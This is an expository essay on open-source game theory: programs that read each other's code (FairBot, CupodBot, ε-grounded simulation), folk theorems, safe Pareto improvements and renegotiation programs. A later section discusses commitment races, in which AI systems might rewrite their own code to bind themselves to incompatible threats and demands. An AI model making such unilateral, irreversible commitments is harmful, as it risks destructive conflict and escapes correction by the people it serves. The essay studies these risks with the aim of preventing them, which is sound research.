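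Critch extends the result to programs that differ from each other and have different limits on proof length. Each program need only cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and search for proofs up to a length that increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate once both limits are large enough.

Searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, and Critch and colleagues point out that programs that try the proof of their own cooperation first finish in a fraction of a second. Opponents whose code is hard to analyze are a harder problem. If FairBot can't prove that its opponent will cooperate, it defects, even against a program that would have cooperated. Such a proof may be too hard to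 find when the opponent is a large neural network.

### Self-fulfilling defection

Löb's theorem applies equally to bad outcomes. Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though a CupodBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will. The result is surprising because CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, which makes it seem friendlier.

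Let p(k) be the sentence "CupodBot with limit k defects against its own copy". If the program finds a proof of p(k) within k characters, its code makes it defect, which makes p(k) true. The system can verify this from the code for every k, so ⊢ (for all k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)). Because k grows faster than its logarithm, the bounded theorem applies, so p(k) is true for every k above some K, and both programs defect. A CupodBot defects only when its search succeeds, so each has found a proof that the other will defect.

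Critch and colleagues discuss three ways of reasoning about the circle that lead to the wrong answer. One is to look for a pattern in smaller values of k, but a program with limit k never consults a program with a smaller limit. Another is to conclude that both answers are possible, but the programs are deterministic and must return one of them. The most popular is to reason that the predictions regress infinitely, so no proof could be short enough to find. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty the FairBot version of the question, around 95% guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof and the programs would defect.

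The same thing can happen in the demand game. Suppose a program demands 50 unless it finds a proof that its opponent will demand 60, in which case it also demands 60 so as not to reward greed. With large limits, two copies both demand 60 and get nothing. If the program instead demands 60 unless it finds a proof that its opponent will demand 50, in which case it demands 50, two copies split the units equally. The result depends on which demand the program tries to prove its opponent will make. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld explains that two programs that output A if they can prove the other outputs A will both output A, whether A is the good outcome or the bad one.

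Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions, whose rules and internal culture other parties can inspect. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they then let each other inspect their rules and culture, a prediction of betrayal can become self-fulfilling. Before they do, they should each adopt a policy of cooperating once they have confirmed that the other side will. This does not require certainty. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other does so with at least that probability, then both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

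### Simulations that stop at random

Oesterheld's 2019 alternative still simulates the opponent but avoids an endless loop. Its ε-grounded FairBot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as the input and copies the resulting action.

When two copies of the program meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. At every level, the program has a probability ε of cooperating without running anything, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it makes the same move, so the two copies always cooperate.

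Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and defects with probability 1 − ε. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for a lone defector and 1 each for mutual defection), the defector expects 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. If ε is 0.01, this is 1.04, far below the 3 from mutual cooperation. A program can do better by defecting only occasionally. If ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates nine times in ten expects about 3.01, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating. For these payoffs, two ε-grounded FairBots are in equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a bound of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets only 4.

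A program with a small ε loses less to defectors but takes longer to run. On average, 1/ε programs run before the chain stops, counting the first, so an ε of 0.01 means about 100 programs. Oesterheld agreed on the podcast that this is wasteful, since the programs pass the same answer back and forth, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and skip most of the work.

The program that opened this section can avoid looping forever in the same way, by demanding 50 with probability ε without running anything. Two copies then always split the units equally. A larger ε has no downside here, because an opponent that demands 60 gets nothing whether the program demands 50 or 60.

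Random stopping does not guarantee an output against every opponent. If the other program runs forever for a reason other than mutual simulation, any simulation of it also runs forever. So for programs of this type, whether premise 1 holds depends on both programs in the pair.

### Which payoffs simulation can reach

With three players, random stopping fails even when everyone uses the same program. Suppose each program stops immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of its opponents. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the number of simulations tends to keep growing. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the probability that the simulations ever finish is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01.

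Programs that simulate each other can avoid looping forever if their simulations all stop together. Every program receives the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulation stops at the same number, so the tree of simulations can be no deeper than that number's position in the list. The simulations then resemble the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and a program can respond to the whole history of play, for instance by punishing whoever defected first.

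Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share a list of random numbers. Simulation-based programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could produce together, including by randomising jointly, if each player gets strictly more than the others could force them down to. In the demand game, this includes the 55/45 average from the previous section, which required a joint coin toss. However, the players must agree on the source of random numbers and how to use it. Oesterheld said on the podcast that programs with slightly different values of ε still finish, but no longer match repeated games exactly.

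Without shared random numbers, programs that simulate each other can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but a single lawyer cannot stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects three times in four. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each independently detects a defection at most three times in four. Both hire lawyers in 9 cases out of 16, and the first pirate then gets 9. In the other 7 cases, the first pirate gets 14 when defecting and 10 when not, for an average of 13. The overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two punish by defecting themselves, the first pirate still averages about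 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation here without shared randomness, provided that no program is deliberately written not to finish. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare texts, can sustain full cooperation without shared randomness.

Two-player games have a related difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second player, who then receives $6 and can keep all of it or return $4. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. A second program that keeps everything one time in four is sent the money three times in four and makes $3 on average when it is. Its overall average is $2.25, compared with $2 for a program that always returns $4. If the first program instead runs two independent simulations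 and sends the money only if both return $4, the same second program averages only about $1.69. The double check works because the second program can return the money without simulating anyone. The general version of the ε-grounded program, which both players would have to use, cannot support this deal.

The full range of payoffs that simulation can reach without shared randomness remains unknown, but the folk theorem holds when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The demand game doesn't meet this condition, because how much a demand of 60 adds to a player's payoff depends on what the other player demands.

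### Proof-based programs against simulation-based ones

Two companies that want to cooperate might choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld shows that their programs will usually still cooperate. Let E be the sentence "the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot". If E is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. So if E is provable, E is true. This implication can itself be proved, so by Löb's theorem E is provable, and both programs cooperate.

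PrudentBot, another program from the 2014 paper, is an exception. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely exploit that program. PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with the always-defecting program with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore proposes a PrudentBot that requires defection only with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot whenever θ is at most 1 − ε.

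These programs still need to aim for the same split. In the demand game, one program may look for a proof that its opponent will accept 40, while the other simulates its opponent and insists on an even split. They would then fail to reach a deal.

### Games with no first mover

Game theorists usually call a game simultaneous if neither player knows the other's action when choosing, and sequential if one player observes the other's action and can respond to it. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* argues that a game between two FairBots fits neither description, because each program's output depends on the other's. Neither program can move first, but they also do not act in ignorance of each other.

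The essay distinguishes this from an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which a player who learned the other's action would have no reason to change their own. A FairBot first proves what the other will do, then acts on that proof.

Some loops have no consistent solution, but they still yield a definite output or a definite probability. The essay's ContrarianBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. When it faces its own copy, a proof that the copy cooperates would make both programs defect, so the proof would be false. In a system that proves only true statements, the search therefore fails and both programs cooperate, though the system cannot prove that they do. In the simulation-based equivalent, a program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise does the opposite of its simulated opponent. It cooperates with its copy with probability 1/(2 − ε),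 which is slightly more than half when ε is small.

The problem appears in the diagrams of compositional game theory, which builds complicated games out of simple ones. The diagrams represent decisions as boxes and information as arrows between them. An arrow can carry a decision's consequences back to the player as a payoff, but a later output cannot be an input to an earlier decision. To represent two FairBots, the essay proposes adding a module called a "crystal ball", which takes a program, an input and a list of acceptable outputs in order of preference. It returns a proof that the program gives one of those outputs, as high on the list as possible, or an error message. The list is necessary because several predictions may be self-fulfilling, as they are for programs like FairBot and CupodBot.

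The essay is right that no order of moves describes what the programs do. But the crystal ball is just a proof-searching program, so this is a limitation of a notation for moves and information. It does not affect the payoff table, which does not represent any order of moves inside the programs.

### Self-reference in the programs and embeddedness of the players

Critch thinks FairBot poses a deeper problem for standard theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer has a causal effect on the other. On a purely causal analysis, either program would do better by printing "defect", since the other's answer would stay the same. But a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch concludes that classical game theory and causal decision theory are inadequate for algorithms that reason about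 each other's source code.

This conclusion is too strong if the players are the designers. For large proof limits, their choice among three of the programs looks like this, with the row designer's payoff first:

| | FairBot | CupodBot | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Filling in two of these cells required Löb's theorem, and settling FairBot against CupodBot required the argument of Duclaux and colleagues. But the completed table can be analyzed like any other. Two FairBots are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always defect. A designer who replaces FairBot with a defector changes the text that the other program reads, which has an ordinary causal effect on that program's answer. Critch's puzzle arises only if one holds both texts fixed and asks what would happen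 if a program printed something that its code rules out.

Self-reference inside the programs therefore does not make the players embedded. The players are the designers, who do not have to predict their own choices, and nothing in the table refers to them. The programs are not players in the sense of decision theory. As Oesterheld observed on the podcast, a program that compares texts just follows its source code rather than maximising expected utility, and the same is true of FairBot.

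However, some programs do weigh their own options, and those can suffer from an embedded agent's problems. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Two copies with large limits on their proof search defect against each other, even though the rule looks like sensible protection against exploitation. If there were a short proof that both defect, each copy could easily prove the sentence, since a conditional with a false condition is true, and would therefore defect. A short proof that both defect would thus make both defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it follows that they do. As in the five-and-ten problem, the program rejects an option because of a conditional that is true only because the program rejects that option.

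A designer who works out how two DIMCIDs play against each other can submit FairBot instead, but an agent that has to choose its action by reasoning about its own code cannot switch to another program. Oesterheld considers it unsettled how the designer's perspective relates to the agent's.

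## Dividing the gains: what reading each other's code leaves unsettled

In the demand game, two designers can each avoid flawed programs like DIMCID, submit a well-made one, and still end up with nothing.

Suppose both designers write Twin, which splits equally only with exact copies of itself, but one types an extra space. The two versions' source code doesn't match, so both demand 60 and both players get nothing. All six premises of the program game still hold. Equilibrium only means that a program does well against the other program in the same equilibrium, and these designers have chosen programs from two different equilibria.

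Proof-based and simulation-based programs would avoid this accident, but they could still disagree about the split. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example that carries over to the demand game. Firm always demands 60. Let *Opportunist* demand 40 from Firm and 60 from every other program. This is sensible because Opportunist gets 60 from any program that concedes and avoids a clash with Firm, which never does.

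Suppose each designer thinks the other will submit Opportunist with probability 80% and Firm with probability 20%. Submitting Firm then earns 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average. Any other program earns at most 40, because both Opportunist and Firm demand 60 from it. So both designers submit Firm and get nothing, even though each had considered that the other might submit Firm and took a risk that was worth taking given what they believed.

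DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium to describe such cases. Each player i has a probability distribution βᵢ over the programs the other might submit, and submits a program that maximises expected payoff under βᵢ. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a subjective equilibrium does not require these beliefs to be right.

### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designers want the same outcome and only need a way to trust each other. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* calls this a collective action problem and contrasts it with a bargaining problem, in which the parties insist on different efficient outcomes. More capable agents should be better at solving collective action problems, since they already agree on the goal. Greater capability may not help in a bargaining problem, because the obstacle is another agent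 that may be just as capable.

The essay argues that demanding half works only if nearly all capable bargainers adopt the same rule, or if the other side will choose its policy as a best response to yours. But you did not choose your demand as a response to theirs, because that would have let them exploit you, and they may have reasoned the same way. Most real disputes are also less symmetrical than the demand game, so it is unclear what "half" would be.

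Folk theorems don't settle how to divide the gains, because they don pick one outcome from the range they allow. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that players who want to settle on one may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal. If two players each expect to get 60 without a deal, both will see a 50/50 agreement as a loss.

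### Making failure cheaper

Players who can't agree on a split may still agree to make a clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each country sends a commission, which can demand the desert or hold back. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both demand it, they go to war and each gets −3.

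If both commissions left their armies at home, rival demands would do no damage and each country would get 1. But an unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5, so both commissions bring their armies. The countries can do better by changing their instructions. Each tells its commission to leave the army at home but to treat rival demands as if each country would still lose 3, on condition that the other country gives the matching instruction. The commissions now face a game with the same numbers as before, so they should play it the same way, whatever that is. The outcome changes only where there would have been a war, and there each country now gets 1.

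Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every player is certain to get at least as much from the modified game G′ as they would have got from the original game G. Nobody has to estimate how likely war was. The argument requires only that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, that removing such actions wouldn't change their play, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that every safe Pareto improvement arises in some program equilibrium, as long as the original play gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

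In the demand game, each program could delegate the bargaining to a subroutine that treats incompatible demands as worth nothing. The subroutines would make the same demands as before, but if those demands were incompatible, both programs would play 40 instead and each player would get 40.

The scheme depends on subroutines that actually bargain as if a clash were worth nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that a negotiator must be very transparent about how it makes decisions to prove this to the other side. Programs with readable code may be transparent enough, but people aren't. Their alternative is a "token game". The players first commit to particular actions in the real game for each possible result of the token game, then bargain by writing down moves that mean nothing in themselves. Others can check afterwards whether the players kept their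 commitments.

To keep the players' incentives the same, a token game has to rescale each player's payoffs linearly. In a version of the game of Chicken discussed by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), a payoff of v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each player -2 instead of -9, while the best payoff stays at 5.

This method cannot help in the demand game. The splits 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60 are all efficient, so neither player's payoff can rise without lowering the other's. The rescaling must therefore leave payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged. Because the rescaling is a straight line, leaving two values unchanged leaves them all unchanged, so a clash would still pay 0. The 2026 paper proves a general version for two players who can also commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Side payments between the players don't help either, since there are never more than 100 units to share.

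The players can get around the limit by involving a third party. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if the players can bet with an outsider on the result of the token game, a safe Pareto improvement exists in essentially every game where the total payoff varies. In the demand game, the players could commit to a real 50/50 split whatever the token result, so that there are always 100 units, and use bets to give each player 0.9v + 6, where v is that player's token payoff. After a token clash, each player gets 6 and the outsider keeps 88. After a token result of 60/40, the players get 60 and 42, so the outsider has to add 2. If 2 is the most the outsider can lose, the bet is worth taking for the outsider whenever a clash is more than about 2% likely.

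All these schemes leave open which improvement the players will use. In the demand game, replacing a clash with 40/40, 50/50 or 60/40 would benefit both players, but they may disagree about which to choose. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem for safe Pareto improvements. They suggest that a player can accept whichever improvement the other demands and still benefit. But a player willing to fight over the original split may also be willing to fight over the choice of improvement.

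### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether players who maximise expected payoff would adopt safe Pareto improvements individually, without first agreeing on one. Their answer uses *renegotiation programs*. The simplest kind contains a default program, such as Firm, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

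1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against it.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both programs' rules to that outcome. If they give the same replacement, it plays its part of that replacement.
4. If they give different replacements, it plays its part of the default outcome.

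Suppose both defaults are Firm, which leads to a clash. Each player gets 40 if both rules replace a clash with 40/40. But if one rule replaces it with 40/40 and the other with 50/50, the players get nothing, even though both wrote programs to avoid that outcome.

The next version therefore lets each program specify a set of acceptable replacements, called its renegotiation set. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. If they don't, the default outcome stands. A program can now accept 60/40 and 40/40 but not 50/50, so it can hold out for the best deal without losing everything if it doesn't get that deal.

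The players have to use the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing one is more like agreeing on a programming language than bargaining over the gains, because a player who dislikes a rule can adjust their renegotiation set to get the same result under it as under the rule they prefer.

Adding an outcome to a fixed renegotiation set can still make a player worse off. Suppose joint lotteries are possible and the only replacement both programs accept is a lottery that gives 60/40 three times in four and nothing otherwise, for an average of 45 and 30. If player 1 adds 40/40 to their set and player 2's program also accepts it, the selection rule may choose 40/40, and player 1 loses 5. Against a program that would otherwise cause a clash, adding 40/40 would gain player 1 40 points. Player 1 would like to add it only in the second situation. The full version therefore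 makes each program's renegotiation set depend on how the other program chooses its own. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

### The Pareto meet minimum

What should a player add? The answer involves a pair of payoffs called the Pareto meet minimum, a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues take from the economist Matthew Rabin. Let E be the set of efficient outcomes. Player i's payoff in the Pareto meet minimum is

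min over a in E of uᵢ(a),

which is what player i gets in the efficient outcome they like least. In the demand game, player 1's least favourite efficient outcome is 40/60 and player 2's is 60/40, so the Pareto meet minimum is 40 each. A clash gives 0 each.

These 40 units are also each player's maximin payoff, but only by coincidence. In the paper's main example, two AI assistants try to schedule a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both sides get 0. The Pareto meet minimum is 1 each, but either side alone can guarantee itself at most 3/7, by choosing slots at random in the right proportions.

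To reach the Pareto meet minimum, each player starts from the outcome their program would otherwise get, then adds every outcome that meets two conditions. It must raise the other player to the minimum if the other player was below it, but no further, and it must leave the player adding it with at least the minimum and no worse off than before. After a clash in the demand game, player 1 adds every outcome from 40/40 to 60/40, and player 2 adds every outcome from 40/40 to 40/60. Only 40/40 is in both sets, so it is always available.

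The theorem starts from any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum. If every player extends their renegotiation set in this way, the new programs are also a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least the Pareto meet minimum. It relies on these assumptions:

- The players know each other's payoffs and can check each other's code.
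- They choose their programs independently.
- If someone adds outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for both.
- A program that doesn't renegotiate treats a renegotiation program as it would treat that program's default.
- Each player is certain that extending their set won't provoke the other program into a less favourable response. At most, the other program will add some of the same outcomes to its own set.

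The proof considers each program that the other player might have submitted. If that program's renegotiation set contains none of the added outcomes, the result doesn't change. If it contains some, each of them is at least as good for both players as the old result, so the selection rule's new choice is too. Extending the set therefore never makes a player worse off. It may not make them better off either, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players who are otherwise indifferent prefer the larger set.

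In the demand game, the theorem reduces a loss of 100 units to 20, but it can't guarantee a smaller loss. If player 1 is confident that player 2's program will accept 60/40, player 1 has no reason to accept 50/50 as well, because the selection rule might choose it. If player 2 is equally confident about 40/60, they end up with 40 each.

More rounds of renegotiation don't remove this limit, even if every round must make both players strictly better off. Each player may believe that if it concedes only a little in each round, the other will concede nearly everything in the last. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a broad class of bargaining games, for any number of rounds, some beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions leave both players barely above the Pareto meet minimum.

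### Finnveden's objection

The assumption about provoking the other program has turned out to be the weak point. DiGiovanni and colleagues defended it by arguing that the other player has nothing to gain from a harsher response, since the added outcomes never give that player more than the Pareto meet minimum unless it was already getting more. Lukas Finnveden objected that the extended program makes its offer to any program that renegotiates, however greedily, so the other player has less to lose from being greedy.

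In the demand game, offering a fallback can leave player 1 worse off. Suppose the default programs clash, and player 2 can either settle for 50/50 or hold out for 40/60. Player 2 thinks player 1's program will accept 40/60 with probability q. Without a fallback, holding out earns player 2 an average of 60q, which beats 50 only if q is above 5/6. With a fallback of 40/40, holding out earns 60q + 40(1 − q), which beats 50 whenever q is above 1/2. If q is 0.7, offering the fallback leads player 2 to hold out, and player 1 gets 40 instead of 50.

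The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but this is a good reason to doubt that players would hold the beliefs it requires. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, accepts the objection and writes that the algorithm "should be reworked". The proposed repair is for player 1's program to offer the 40/40 fallback only if the other program doesn't bargain harder because of the offer. A player whose program did so would lose the fallback and again risk a clash. DiGiovanni expects this repair to be straightforward but has yet to confirm that it works formally, so the argument for guaranteeing each player 40 is unfinished.

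Even a conditional offer may not be enough. James Faville and Finnveden also point out that bargainers might base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all. A player who refuses to renegotiate might then demand more from anyone known to be willing to.

DiGiovanni's agenda also covers what the other player would want to check before agreeing to renegotiate. One candidate is *participation independence*, which means that a player's demands are the same as if the other had refused to renegotiate. Without it, a player might agree to a fallback and the other might demand more because failure had become less harmful. In a program game, the designers choose independently, so neither can adjust their default program to the other's decision. This solves only part of the problem, because a player still has to read the other's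 code to learn what the program would have done against an opponent that refused.

### Choices that carry no evidence

The proof keeps player 1's beliefs about player 2 fixed when comparing player 1's old program with the extended one. According to Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, this requires each agent either to believe that its own choice gives negligible evidence about what the others will choose, or to ignore such evidence when choosing, as a causal decision theorist would.

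This is again the program game's third premise, that the players choose independently. A designer who took their own choice of Firm as a sign that the other had also chosen Firm would no longer expect to earn 48 from it, and might not submit it. The same designer might notice that a fallback reduces the loss from being greedy, and conclude that the other had noticed too. Taking such evidence into account could therefore make a deal more or less likely, and the theorem doesn't cover either case.

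Independence is least plausible when one model writes both programs, as in the language-model experiments. The theorem also does not cover players who commit one after the other, or who lock in demands before seeing what the other side has done. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but says this needs more careful checking.

### What the code does not reveal

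So far, we have assumed that both players know all the payoffs. In practice, a player who reads the other's code may learn what the program will do but not how strong its owner is or how much a failed deal would hurt them. This private information can cause bargaining to break down even when neither player is overconfident about the other's program.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that offers its neighbour a share of some territory without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. If the country thinks its neighbour is probably weak, it offers too little to satisfy a strong neighbour, which then goes to war. A strong neighbour could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and that knowledge would make a surprise attack worthwhile.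 So the neighbour keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment. Each player submits a device that reveals their private information only to a player whose device commits to the agreed deal. Anyone who submits a different device learns nothing and is punished. The neighbour can then admit inspectors from a government that has already bound itself not to attack.

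With such devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and give each player at least what they could expect while being punished, given what they know about themselves. In earlier models without verifiable disclosure, a deal also had to give nobody a reason to lie about their private information, which ruled out some efficient deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton show how programs can approximate these equilibria by extending the simulations that stop at random. But this result is another folk theorem, so although it adds efficient deals to the list of possible ones, the two countries can still hold out for different deals on that list.

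### A failure that standard game theory can describe

The program game can explain a clash between two programs that have read each other perfectly, without any addition to the model. The clash is one of the outcomes in the game's payoff table, and the designers' beliefs about each other's programs explain how they reached it. This explanation only requires dropping the assumption that those beliefs are correct, and Cartesian agents are often wrong about their environment.

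Two embedded agents with perfect models of themselves could still want 60 units each out of 100, so modelling the designers as part of the world would not settle how to divide the units. An embedded model would matter if it changed what each side could infer about the other, for example because both came from the same training process. It might also explain where the 80% and 20% came from, which the program game takes as given, and show whether two bargainers who learn by haggling with each other would ever arrive at better numbers.

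## Who commits first: deliberation that takes time

The program game's second premise is that both players fix their programs before either program reads the other. But players need time to think, and each can choose when to stop and submit. Suppose player 2 is still thinking when player 1 submits Firm, the program that always demands 60. If player 2 finds out, the best reply is a program that demands 40 against Firm. Either player can therefore gain by submitting early.

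### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this incentive could draw powerful AI systems into disastrous conflicts. The argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. It has four steps:

1. A consequentialist that learns of a binding commitment gives in to it whenever that is better than a clash, even if the other side committed only to extract a concession.
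2. Each side therefore gains by committing first, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time.
3. So each side commits sooner than it otherwise would, when it has thought less and knows less about the other.
4. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and then neither can back down.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. For one, it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For the other, it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allots, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get from any deal.

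The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both recommend 50/50 in the demand game, but they often differ. Suppose two parties divide 100 units and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives 50/50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party twice as much as the second, about 67 to 33, because the most the first could get is 100 and the most the second could get is 50. If each party insists on the solution that favours it, they demand about 117 units between them, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

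One objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its own code, which others could read to verify the change. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing such conflicts, but does not predict that they will happen by default.

### The order in which agents learn

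Who commits first depends on which commitments each agent has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose one designer wrote Flexible ten years ago and another wrote Firm this morning. Flexible reads Firm and demands 40, so Firm still has the first-mover advantage.

Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, uses the term "logical time" for a similar ordering. A calculation is later in logical time than the calculations it depends on. For example, a chess player might imagine moving a bishop, see that the next few moves lead to a loss, and leave the bishop where it is. The real game is later in logical time than the imagined one because it depends on it.

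In logical time, an agent that predicts another agent's decision is trying to decide after it. This is often useful, but not in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so it is better to decide earlier. Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition, not a formal theory, and it does not order every pair of decisions, since two FairBots, for instance, form a loop.

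Because deliberation takes time, two agents can start racing to commit before they exchange any messages. An agent can lose its advantage just by working out what its opponent will do.

### Races that an ordinary game can represent

Many races to commit first do depend on how long each agent takes. DiGiovanni's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either sees that the other has done the same.

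We can put numbers on this example using the demand game. Suppose each AI is equally likely to finish thinking at any moment in the next ten days. It then locks in a demand of 60, unless it has already verified that the other has done so, in which case it demands 40. Verification takes half a day. Each AI can also rush and finish within five days. Their average payoffs are:

| | Other takes up to 10 days | Other takes up to 5 days |
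|---|---|---|
| **Takes up to 10 days** | 45.1, 45.1 | 40.2, 50.1 |
| **Takes up to 5 days** | 50.1, 40.2 | 40.5, 40.5 |

Each AI does better by rushing, no matter what the other does, but if both rush, the chance of a clash rises from about 10% to 19% and both end up worse off. Choosing how long to think is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the agents aren't embedded.

Each AI could lock in 60 unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. This conditional commitment is Opportunist from the previous section. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI may expect the other side to exploit such a condition by demanding more, and so prefer to commit unconditionally. A hasty unconditional commitment could also rule out a later safe Pareto improvement.

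Economists have modelled commitment as a move in bargaining games for decades, building on Thomas Schelling's 1956 observation that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that lapse at random times, after which negotiators can make new ones. If their strategies depend only on the current situation, the only equilibrium outcome is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give way first.

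*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* considers larger groups, whose members can declare before each vote that they will reject any share below some threshold. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability. There is always an inefficient equilibrium if a deal requires unanimity, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

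People may race less than these models predict. Chlass and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let participants commit to rejecting low offers before an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Participants used commitments, but less aggressively than the theory predicted.

### The boomerang protocol

Ordinary game theory can also help design rules that make a race less dangerous. One proposal, the boomerang protocol, requires players to register their commitments in a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. It has three main rules:

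1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. The decision about a later commitment can depend on the decision about an earlier one, but not the other way round.

The second rule prevents a new race. Without it, a player could gain by being the first to announce that they will keep their commitment.

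Suppose the delay is one minute. Alice registers a demand of 60 after one second, and Bob registers the same demand a second later, before seeing hers. In the original race they would both get nothing. Here they have most of a minute to notice the problem. Bob can submit the sealed decision "withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment; otherwise keep mine". If Alice withdraws, Bob gets 60, the same as if he had held out unconditionally. If she keeps her commitment, Bob withdraws, demands 40 and gets it, whereas holding out would give him nothing. The conditional decision is therefore never worse than holding out. If Alice expects Bob to choose it, she keeps her commitment, and they divide the units 60/40.

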